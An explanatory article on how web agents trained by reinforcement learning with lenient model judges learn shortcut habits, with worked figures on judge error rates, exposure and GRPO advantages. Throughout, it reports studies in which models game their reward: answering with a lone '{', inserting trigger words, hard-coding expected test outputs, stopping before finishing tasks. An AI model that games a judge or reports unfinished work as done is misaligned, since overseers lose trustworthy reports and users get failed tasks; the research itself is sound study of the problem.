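# Shortcut habits of web agents trained on lenient model judges

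## What does it mean for a web agent to learn from a lenient judge?

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out a task for a user, such as comparing two laptops or booking a table. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate examples of competent browsing. Many then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a reward for the attempts that succeed, and becomes more likely to act as it did in those attempts. On the open web there is rarely an automatic way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, so developers commonly leave that decision to a second model, the judge. A lenient judge passes many failed attempts, so an agent trained on its decisions is rewarded for those failures. Over thousands of attempts, the agent can develop shortcut habits, which are ways of acting that win the judge's approval more often than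 they complete the task.

### From page to verdict

The agent works in a loop. It receives the state of the browser, usually a screenshot and the page's address, writes some reasoning, and issues an action such as a click, a scroll or a line of typing. The browser executes the action and the agent receives the next page. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training such agents on live websites, gives the agent 13 actions. Twelve operate the browser, and the other, done, delivers the final answer. A run, or trajectory, is one attempt at a task. It ends when the agent issues done, when there is a technical failure, or when the agent reaches the step limit, which is 15 at first and 30 later in training.

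Suppose a user asks for the cheapest refundable hotel in Lisbon for two nights in March and wants it added to a saved list. In a thorough run, the agent opens a booking site, sets the city and dates, filters for free cancellation and sorts by price. It opens the cheapest result and reads the cancellation terms, since the price on a results page may be for a non-refundable rate. It saves the hotel, opens the list to check that it was added, and only then issues done with the hotel's name and price.

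In the usual set-up, the agent gets a single binary reward when the task is complete and zero at every step before, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues apply that one verdict to every turn of the run. The click that opened the wrong hotel and the click that corrected the mistake therefore get identical credit. Opening the saved list to check it earns no reward by itself, so training reinforces the check only if runs that include it pass more often than runs that leave it out.

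In their scheme, the judge reads only runs that the agent ended with `done`. A run that hits the step limit automatically scores zero, however close the agent came to completing the task, so the agent can earn reward only by declaring the task finished.

### Why a model decides, and what it reads

Some benchmarks use rules instead of a model judge. They host copies of websites and either compare the agent's answer with a stored one or inspect the state of the site. Even in this controlled setting, rules can reject correct answers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because it did not exactly match the stored text. Across the paper's data, the official rules recognized only 55.9% of the runs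 that human experts considered successful.

On live websites, there is usually no rule for checking whether an agent succeeded. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, a training environment of nearly 300,000 web tasks, note that only a small minority of benchmarks supply reference answers, and that many tasks can't have one because the user did not ask a question. For example, comparing an agent's output with a stored string can't show whether a hotel is on a list. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for using a model judge in *Weblica*, Apple's set of replica and synthetic websites for training agents.

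Judges receive quite different inputs. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one of the early systems for live sites, gives the judge the task, the agent's final answer and the last three screenshots, and asks for a 0 or a 1. Zhou, Yang and colleagues argued that judging only the outcome is the easiest task to give a model, and that step-by-step judging was too noisy because the models of the time hallucinated. Yang and colleagues also supply three recent screenshots, and add a log of the agent's actions with the browser's responses. The judge in Weblica receives every screenshot and action, along with criteria specific to the task. Some judges also receive the agent's written reasoning, and *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that this can sway them toward a pass even when the actions and pages stay the same.

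A short excerpt is enough to judge some tasks. A final screenshot of the shopping cart shows whether a product is in it, but three screenshots of a hotel page cannot establish that no cheaper hotel existed.

### Counting a judge's errors

Take 100 runs, of which 40 completed the task and 60 did not, and a judge that passes 57 of them.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 30 | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
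| Task not done | 27 (false positives) | 33 | 60 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 27 of 60, or 0.45. The false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects, here 10 of 40, or 0.25. Precision is the share of passed runs that were actually successful, here 30 of 57, or about 53%.

Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. If the same judge grades 100 runs from a weaker agent that completes only 20 tasks, it will pass 15 real successes and 36 failures, and its precision will drop to 29%. Agreement with humans, the figure developers quote most readily, is even less informative. Kar and colleagues report 88% agreement for their judge. In 100 runs of which 60 failed, that judge would pass one failure in five if all 12 of its errors were false positives, and none if they were all false negatives.

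Leniency is best defined by the judge's false-positive rate on the runs that the agent produces during training. A strict judge has a low false-positive rate on those runs, but it usually rejects more real successes.

The most useful measurements come from Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They built a new judge, the Universal Verifier, and compared it with two older ones on CUAVerifierBench, a set of human-labeled runs. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark reads the screenshots and the final answer but not the action log. WebJudge, from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, reads the action log and a selection of relevant screenshots but not the final answer. The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria from the task before it has access to the run. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion, analyzes the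 most relevant ones for each, and decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

All the labeled runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labeled 140 of them, and outside annotators hired through the company Browserbase labeled 106 more. The table gives each judge's error rates against the human verdict on whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

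| Judge | Model inside | False positives, in-house set | False negatives, in-house set | False positives, outside set | False negatives, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

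The outside set is the harsher test. The published accuracy figures imply that only about 17 of its 106 runs were real successes, and that the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o passed roughly 53 failures alongside 15 successes. If those verdicts had been used as rewards, more than three in four rewards would have gone to failed runs. For the Universal Verifier, the outside figure of 0.08 is a better guide than the in-house 0.01, because its designers tuned it on the in-house runs. The false-negative rates on the outside set are shaky, since with so few successes a single run moves them by about six points.

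Rosset and colleagues also put a stronger model, GPT-5.2, inside the old judges, and conclude from the result that their new verifier's advantage lies in its design. The scores for overall agreement support this. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.31 to 0.43 for the WebVoyager judge on the in-house set and fell from 0.44 to 0.33 for WebJudge, against 0.64 for the new verifier. But the stronger model made the WebVoyager judge much less lenient, cutting its false-positive rate from 0.45 to 0.10 on the in-house set and from 0.60 to 0.28 outside it. In-house, the judge also went from rejecting a quarter of real successes to rejecting nearly half. Someone who wants a strict judge and can accept discarding good runs can therefore get much of the improvement by changing the model.

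Rosset and colleagues ran each benchmark's own judge and the Universal Verifier over nearly 3,000 runs by two agents, Fara-7B and one based on the more capable GPT-5. Among the runs that the Universal Verifier rejected, the benchmarks' judges passed a larger share of the GPT-5 agent's. The share was 60% for Fara-7B and 72% for the GPT-5 agent on WebVoyager, 23% and 49% on Online-Mind2Web, and 25% and 49% on WebTailBench. Perhaps a stronger agent fails in ways that look more like success. But some of the rise must be an artifact, because the Universal Verifier wrongly rejects about a third of real successes, and a stronger agent has more of those to reject.

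Earlier results were worse. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs from five benchmarks and tested 12 model judges on them. None reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Later judges did slightly better on the same benchmark. Yang and colleagues measured about 73% precision for two of their own judges and cite published figures of 74% and 76% for two versions of WebJudge. These figures may be too high, because human labelers can be lenient too. When Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the benchmark's experts had marked as successes, they counted eight as failures under their own guidelines.

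Much better judges now exist, at least in some settings. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which trains agents in its own 16 applications, had annotators re-score 480 runs that its judge had accepted. They found 475 full successes and five partial ones, a precision of 99.0%. (Its 5.2% "false-negative rate" is the share of rejected runs that were successes, so it is not comparable to the rates in the table.) For live websites, *Fara-1.5* (2026) filters training runs with the Universal Verifier's process score, which rates how well the agent executed the task and does not penalize it for obstacles outside its control, such as a login wall. Against human process labels, that score had a false-positive rate of 0.04 on the in-house set and 0.20 on the outside set. A developer who adopts the strictest judge available can still end up with a fairly lenient reward, depending on which of the judge's outputs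 is used in training.

### How a verdict changes the agent

Two training methods dominate this literature, and a judge's mistakes do different damage in each.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and scores the attempts against one another. Yang and colleagues use groups of five. Say the judge passes two of five runs at the hotel task. Training then makes the agent's actions in those two runs more likely and its actions in the other three less likely. If all five runs get the same verdict, training drops the group because there is nothing to compare. Suppose one of the passed runs never saved the hotel, and one of the rejected runs did everything right. Training then reinforces the unfinished run as strongly as the real success, and makes the agent less likely to repeat the correct run that the judge rejected.

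Filtered cloning is simpler. The agent attempts tasks, the judge discards the runs it rejects, and the agent is trained to imitate the rest. Zhou and colleagues trained their agent this way, as did Bai and colleagues, who specify that failed runs have zero weight, so the agent isn't trained to avoid them. A false negative therefore only removes one usable example, while a false positive trains the agent to imitate a failed run. This means a strict judge does little harm. Bai and colleagues knowingly accepted the loss of some good runs when they gave their judge detailed criteria, which raised its precision but made it reject somewhat more of them.

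Yang and colleagues trained the same starting model with filtered cloning and with GRPO. The agent's success rate fell below 30% under filtered cloning and rose above 50% under GRPO. They credit the reinforcement learning updates for the difference. False positives accumulating in the cloned data could cause the same decline, but the cloning baseline also lacked some other components of GRPO, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

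A lenient judge can affect a web agent even before reinforcement learning begins. Kar and colleagues used their judge to select the 51,700 demonstration runs from which their agent first learned to browse, so the agent also learned from any flawed runs the judge accepted.

### Four habits on one task

In the Lisbon hotel example, an agent that stops early finds the right hotel, reports its name and price, and issues `done` without adding the hotel to the list. As in the cereal case, it does the search but skips the action the user asked for.

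When an agent answers from search-result snippets, it types the request into a search engine, reads a line offering refundable rooms from 58 euros, and reports that hotel. The price may be for other dates, but the agent has not opened any page where it could check.

Taking the first plausible item looks more diligent. The agent goes to the booking site, enters the dates and opens the first hotel with a free-cancellation label. The room is refundable and available, but there may be cheaper ones further down the page.

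The last habit is skipping the final check. The agent filters, sorts and compares properly, then clicks save and declares the task done without checking that the save worked. If the site responded with a sign-in window, the list is empty.

All four runs end with an answer that sounds right, naming a real hotel and a believable price. Most of the evidence against them is missing from the record because the agents skipped the steps that would have produced it. An agent that never sorted by price leaves no screenshot of the cheaper hotels, and one that never opened the saved list leaves no screenshot showing that it was empty. Even a judge that checked every screenshot would have to notice the skipped steps.

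A short run isn't necessarily a bad one. During training in OpenWebRL, the agent's average run shrank from 14.0 steps to 8.9, while its average success rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 68.4%. Its written reasoning also included more passages that checked a task's conditions one by one. The agent seems to have wasted fewer steps rather than cut corners. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because model judges also scored the benchmarks, and the judge for WebVoyager was GPT-4o, the model used in the most lenient judge in the table above.

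Checking the result helps tell an efficient run from a shortcut. If someone opens the saved list, sorts the hotels by price and reads the cancellation terms, the efficient run's answer holds up, while the shortcut's often does not. A shortcut can still give the right answer, since the first plausible hotel is sometimes the cheapest, so the habit shows up only over many runs, as a gap between how often the judge approves and how often the agent completes the task.

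Developers have sound reasons to prefer short runs, so in practice it is easy to overlook the difference between an efficient run and an incomplete one. Yang and colleagues kept only the shortest passed demonstration for each task, and Bai and colleagues capped the number of steps partly to favor shorter successes. These choices select efficient runs when the judge is accurate, but when it is lenient, the shortest passed run may well be the one that left out part of the task.

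### Two grades of evidence

Evidence for a habit is direct if someone measured the habit in web agents trained on a model judge. It is indirect if it comes from related training, such as training models to answer problems in text, or from agents not yet trained on such a judge.

The cereal run is indirect evidence about training. It shows that an agent will sometimes stop at the cart and that a judge will sometimes pass it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. A behavior's propensity is how often the agent produces it, and its exposure is that propensity multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate on the behavior. But nobody trained the cereal agent on that judge's verdict, so the run doesn't show that stopping at the cart would have become more common. Yang and colleagues did train an agent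 on a weak judge, and it earned higher rewards than agents trained on better judges while succeeding at substantially fewer tasks. That is direct evidence of reward hacking, but the reward and success curves don't show which habit the agent had learned.

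## How does a judge's mistake turn into a habit?

A judge's mistake affects training only if the agent already sometimes does what the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose a judge would accept a final answer consisting of a single bracket. A web agent that always answers in sentences never collects that reward, so the flaw has no effect on its training. But if the judge also accepts hotel prices copied from search results, and the agent copies them in one run out of five, training reinforces the copying from the first batch of runs.

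### Exposure

Exposure is how often the agent makes a given mistake (its propensity) multiplied by how often the judge passes that mistake (the false-positive rate). In an invented example, an agent wrongly reports a price from a search snippet in 4% of its runs, and the judge passes 80% of those failures. The agent also wrongly settles for the first plausible hotel in 40% of its runs, and the judge passes 30% of those. The exposures are 0.032 and 0.12, or 32 and 120 undeserved rewards per thousand runs. Testing the judge alone would make the snippet mistake look worse, but the agent gets almost four times as much undeserved reward from settling for the first hotel.

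In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on math problems, using a small model judge to recheck answers that a rule had rejected. They tried an off-the-shelf judge and a version of it that they had fine-tuned to check answers. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and helped it recognize more of the correct answers, but the trained model learned to fool only the fine-tuned judge. After about 450 training iterations, the model began to answer with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and its rewards diverged from the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-4o. The off-the-shelf judge had similar weaknesses, accepting meaningless symbols in 23.6% of direct tests, but the trained model never exploited them. Huang and colleagues suspected that the trained model was too weak to do so.

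A judge's mistake can't become a habit if the model never produces the output that the judge wrongly accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) rigged an arithmetic checker to pass any answer containing the word "python". One of the models they trained on it never wrote the word, and it learned as if the checker were accurate.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same limit mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. They sort a model's responses into types and work out how GRPO changes the share of each. Up to a scaling factor, the share pᵢ of type i changes at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where fᵢ is the type's average score and f̄ is the average over all types. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A type's share grows if it scores above average and shrinks if it scores below, but a share of zero stays at zero,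 however highly the judge would have scored that type. A real model hardly ever gives a behavior a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit applies to behaviors too rare to appear in the training runs.

### What one undeserved pass is worth

Exposure counts undeserved rewards, but GRPO does not weight all rewards equally. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, the run's advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the agent toward or away from what it did in that run.

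In a group of eight, let q be the share of runs that the judge passed. Rewards are 1 or 0, so the average is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7). A passed run therefore gets an advantage of (1−q) divided by that figure, which simplifies to

√(7(1−q) / (8q))

and a rejected run gets −√(7q / (8(1−q))).

| Runs passed, out of 8 | Advantage of a passed run | Advantage of a rejected run |
|---|---|---|
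| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

Imagine that eight attempts at the Lisbon hotel task all fail, and that the judge passes only the one in which the agent never saved the hotel. That run gets an advantage of about 2.5, and nothing in the group pulls the other way. On an easier task, the judge might pass the same kind of unfinished run along with five proper successes. The unfinished run then gets 0.54, and so does each of the five successes. The same mistake by the judge counts more than four times as much on the hard task. (In groups of five, the size used in OpenWebRL, the same calculation gives a single passed run at most about 1.8.)

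Harder tasks can also make a model more likely to take shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests five models on text-based games built so that researchers can detect cheating. For most of the models and games tested, cheating increased with difficulty. The models were not being trained, so the result concerns only how a model tends to behave before training. If web agents behave the same way, hard tasks both lead to more shortcuts and increase the effect of each undeserved pass on training.

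### Thirty-six runs on mathematics problems

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A model judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. The study used seven different judges.

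One study listed 14 patterns known to fool model judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. It measured each judge's false-positive rate by submitting every pattern as the answer to 471 problems. It measured propensity, or how often the model already produced these patterns, by sampling the model's answers before training.

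The model rarely produced these patterns by itself, with only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses falling into any of the 14 groups. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three starting models so that every pattern appeared at every dose. This kept the model's tendency to produce a pattern from simply tracking the judges' leniency.

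The researchers did 36 main runs of 300 training steps each, 33 with planted patterns and three without. At each step the model made eight attempts at each of 32 problems. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern that the model exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and false-positive rate. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in only two, and in five runs it had neither. Every exploited pattern started with an exposure of at least 1.92 undeserved rewards per step, which is less than 1% of the 256 responses.

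Six further runs separated the two factors. In each run, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted the model would exploit one first and a single factor predicted the other. Exposure was right in all six. In four of them, the judge accepted the pattern exploited first less often than the other, but the model produced it about four to six times as often.

The researchers also trained against Huang and colleagues' two judges, an original and a fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original did so on 13%. When the researchers trained the same three starting models on hard problems, all three exploited the fine-tuned judge and one exploited the original. So a judge can improve on a standard test while getting worse on the answers that training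 will find.

Exposure also roughly predicted when a pattern would take off. Patterns collected between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards before taking off, and doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the wait. But this holds only among runs with the same training settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analyzed 325 runs in which models learned to cheat on programming problems, and models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to make cheating the norm. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each one all affected the timing. With more attempts, cheating became the norm sooner, probably because a rare behavior had more chances to appear. Exposure is therefore more useful for ranking loopholes within one training run than for comparing risk between runs.

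Deng and colleagues also report a case in which the most common kind of faulty program was not the one that took over. In one of their set-ups, the model could earn full reward by passing a few example tests shown in the problem. Most of the faulty programs that passed were ordinary wrong solutions, and only a few had the expected outputs written directly into the code. Yet the hard-coded programs eventually dominated training. Perhaps a trick that works on any problem spreads more easily than an honest error that happens to pass. For a web agent, taking the first result would be such a trick, while misreading a date would be an honest error.

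### Hard problems and later takeovers

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved once or twice in eight tries. Across twelve pairs of runs that differed only in using hard or easy problems, the model exploited a pattern on hard problems in seven pairs and on easy ones in none. The judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern responses in both cases, so leniency cannot explain the gap. The group averages did differ. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones, which gave a passed response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

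The replicator equation also implies that a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 60% can therefore spread when the judge passes a fifth of all responses, but not when it passes two thirds.

The hard and easy sets came partly from different collections of problems, so the comparison is imperfect. However, programming experiments gave a similar result. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that cheating began about 70 steps later on average when the training problems were easier. They attribute the delay to the larger number of correct answers competing for reward.

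In six runs, two of them among the main 36, a second pattern spread after the first had taken over, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. Exposure does not predict what happens after the first takeover. Once one pattern fills most of every group, the group's average rises to the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern, so only something the judge accepts more often can spread. When the researchers blocked a winning pattern by rule, the model exploited another. A web agent could likewise move from a common shortcut to a rarer one that its judge accepts more often, provided it still tries the rarer one occasionally.

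### What may not carry over to browsing

None of these runs involved a browser, and several differences could matter.

The patterns were short, fixed pieces of text, so the researchers could test each judge on exactly what the model would write. A web shortcut is a way of acting over many pages and leaves a different record on every site. The judge may accept the shortcut on one task and catch it on another, which makes both factors harder to measure.

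The researchers also had to plant the patterns in the mathematics runs. Such planting is probably unnecessary for web agents, because stopping when the right page appears, or trusting a search snippet, is ordinary browsing behavior. If so, web shortcuts may start with far more exposure than any of the planted patterns.

Unlike a lone "{", a web shortcut sometimes solves the problem, so even a perfect judge will sometimes reward it. Correct rewards may therefore remove the shortcut more slowly than they would remove the "{". The judges in the mathematics runs were also given the right answer, which a judge of live web tasks usually lacks.

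The result also comes from a single small model, and larger ones may find flaws that were not on the list of 14. The general mechanism seems more likely to apply elsewhere, because it depends on how GRPO works and not on the subject matter. That reason doesn't apply to the exact figures, such as the threshold of 1.92 rewards per step.

### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

The false-positive rate also doesn't separate random mistakes from systematic ones, a distinction central to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. A random mistake is independent of what the agent did, while a systematic mistake depends on some feature of the run, such as its format or the evidence it leaves out. An agent can learn to exploit a systematic false positive if it can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi conclude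 that the kind of mistake matters more than how often the judge makes it.

For random mistakes, a single number describes most of the effect:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the gap between how often the judge passes real successes and how often it passes failures. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes both equally often has a J of 0. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the agent improves whenever J is above zero, though more slowly when J is low. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. They found the predicted turning point when they trained a model on programming tasks with artificially flipped rewards. In practice, random mistakes can also lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi's summary of those experiments gives final accuracies of 14.6% and 16.0% at a J of 0.3, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. The lower figure came from noise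 made up mostly of false positives.

By this measure, every web judge that Rosset and colleagues tested could train a good agent if its mistakes were random. The most lenient, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, has a J of 0.31 on the in-house runs and 0.28 on the outside ones. But a judge that works from the evidence in a run makes mistakes that depend on the run.

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake. They trained models on sums of long decimal numbers, whose answers a program can always check, and deliberately introduced errors into the reward. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved on a single attempt after training.

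| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models scored a few points lower when the judge passed half of all wrong answers at random, and much lower when it passed every answer that contained one particular word. The damage depended on the word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of working that was otherwise mostly sound. They stopped improving early because nearly every answer passed, so the reward no longer separated right from wrong. Models rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code instead of doing the arithmetic, and made up the code's output because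 they couldn't run it. They lost the arithmetic ability they had started with.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference as conditional advantage, or how much better or worse responses containing a trigger truly are than their group. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. Phrases that accompanied worse answers led to collapse if the model used them often before training, and usually faded if it used them rarely. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the model used the first in 12.8% of its answers before training and the second in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" drove true performance down to 2%, as the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. Rewarding "let me verify" left true performance at 89%.

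The effect also depended on how often the trigger was rewarded. When the checker passed "python" answers only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word at all. This does not show that a judge that passes half of an agent's failed shortcuts is safe. The arithmetic models could reach about 90% accuracy honestly within a few hundred steps, so honest answers soon got more reward than the trigger did. Web agents improve more slowly, so a shortcut that is rewarded half the time may get more reward than honest work for much longer.

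False negatives can shape behavior too. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. It still had to get the sum right, so the error delayed its progress but did not replace the arithmetic.

### A thorough strategy and a shortcut under two judges

The following example applies this to a web agent that can either do a difficult task thoroughly or take a shortcut, such as reporting the first plausible hotel. Several figures are invented, and the last column marks them.

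| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough runs that truly succeed | 30% | 30% | Invented |
| Shortcut runs that truly succeed | 10% | 10% | Invented |
| Real successes that the judge passes | 76% | 68% | Measured by Rosset and colleagues; assumed equal for both strategies |
| Failed shortcuts that the judge passes | 45% | 1% | Measured on failed runs of all kinds; assumed to hold for shortcuts |
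| Failed thorough runs that the judge passes | 10% | 1% | Lenient: invented. Strict: measured on failed runs of all kinds |

The lenient figures come from the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o and the strict figures from the Universal Verifier, both on the in-house runs. The 10% is invented, based on a guess that failures are easier to catch when the agent worked thoroughly. For example, an agent that sorted the hotels by price and then picked the wrong one leaves a screenshot showing the cheaper hotel.

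The average reward of each strategy is the share of its runs that the judge passes. Under the lenient judge:

- shortcut: 0.10 × 0.76 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.481
- thorough: 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.298

Under the strict judge:

- shortcut: 0.10 × 0.68 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.077
- thorough: 0.30 × 0.68 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.211

The lenient judge gives the shortcut a higher average reward than thoroughness. As training moves the agent toward the shortcut, its average reward rises from 0.298 to 0.481 while its true success rate falls from 30% to 10%, so a developer who looked only at the reward would see steady progress.

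In one GRPO update on a group of eight runs, four shortcuts and four thorough, the lenient judge might typically pass two shortcuts and one thorough run. Each passed run then has an advantage of 1.21 and each rejected run −0.72. The advantages average +0.24 for the shortcuts and −0.24 for the thorough runs, so the update favors the shortcut, even though about five in six of the shortcuts this judge passes are failures.

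Filtered cloning with the lenient judge also makes shortcuts more common. Suppose the agent starts with equal numbers of shortcuts and thorough runs, imitates only the runs the judge passed, and then produces each kind in the proportion it imitated (a simplification). Each round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to thorough runs by 0.481/0.298, or about 1.6, so after three rounds 81% of the agent's runs are shortcuts. With the strict judge, the share instead falls to about 5%.

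The damage comes more from the difference between 45% and 10% than from the 45% itself. If the lenient judge passed 45% of all failed runs, including thorough ones, the shortcut would still earn 0.481, but thoroughness would earn 0.543. That judge makes more mistakes than the one in the example, yet training on it produces a better agent, because its mistakes do not depend on how the agent failed.

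On easier tasks, the thorough strategy gets more reward than the shortcut. If the shortcut still succeeds 10% of the time, the lenient judge gives it more reward on average for every task that the thorough strategy solves less than about 58% of the time. The shortcut would probably also succeed more often on easier tasks, which would raise this break-even point. If it always succeeded a third as often as the thorough strategy, the break-even point would be about 63%.

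The 10% is invented, but on the original task the shortcut keeps its lead unless the judge passes more than about 36% of failed thorough runs. Some judges might, since a long, careful-looking record could itself persuade them.

A moderately stricter judge may also be enough to reverse the order. If nothing else changes, thoroughness ranks first once the judge passes less than about 25% of failed shortcuts. Recent general-purpose judges are close to that threshold. In *VeriCUA* (2026), which compares judges for agents that operate computers and phones, a vision-language model passed 15%, 25% and 28% of failed runs in three test environments. Those rates cover all kinds of failure, but the example depends on the rate for one particular shortcut, which could be much higher or lower.

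## What has been observed in training runs with lenient judges?

In the invented example, a lenient judge gave the agent higher rewards as the agent got worse. The clearest real case is OpenWebRL, where Yang and colleagues trained the same web agent with three judges and compared its rewards with its success on a separate benchmark.

### One agent, three judges

The agent was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. It was first trained to imitate 412 successful runs on 70 websites by a far larger model of the same family. It then trained for 90 rounds on about 2,200 live-web tasks, producing about 54,000 runs. The default judge was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Training one agent took about 43,200 calls to that judge and cost about $545. To avoid the expense, Yang and colleagues trained their own eight-billion-parameter judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts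 and explanations on 12,500 runs. The third judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size.

For each judge, Yang and colleagues plotted the average reward during training and the agent's success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The two curves looked much alike with GPT-4.1 and the home-made judge. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent earned higher rewards but succeeded at substantially fewer tasks, which they call clear reward hacking. The judge's size can't be the reason, since the home-made judge was no larger.

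The two better judges produced agents of about equal strength. The table gives success rates under each benchmark's official scoring.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| Trained with GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Trained with the home-made judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

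In one of their examples, the agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. The website's location was set to Quincy, Washington, and the agent never changed it. It filtered for five stars and reported a dentist 0.2 miles away, but that was the distance from the search center in Quincy. The answer included a name, an address and a rating, but the home-made judge rejected it because the location was wrong.

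On 500 runs held out from its training, the home-made judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of successes recognized, was 92.1%. These figures imply that both judges passed about 297 runs, both rejected about 152, and they disagreed on 51. The home-made judge therefore passed at most about a quarter of the runs that GPT-4.1 rejected, even if every disagreement was a false positive.

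These results measure agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. GPT-4.1 also scored the Online-Mind2Web curves, using three screenshots per run, as it did in training. The comparison can reveal failures that Qwen3-VL-8B passed and GPT-4.1 caught, but not failures that both would pass. If GPT-4.1 accepts a hotel that the agent never compared with others, an agent trained on GPT-4.1 could learn to skip the comparison without a gap appearing between its curves. The official scores are a partial safeguard because they come from other models (o4-mini for Online-Mind2Web and GPT-4o for the other two benchmarks).

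### Reading the gap between reward and success

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies judges that grade responses against written criteria. It treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while the true reward stalls or falls. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so developers have to use a stricter, independent evaluation instead.

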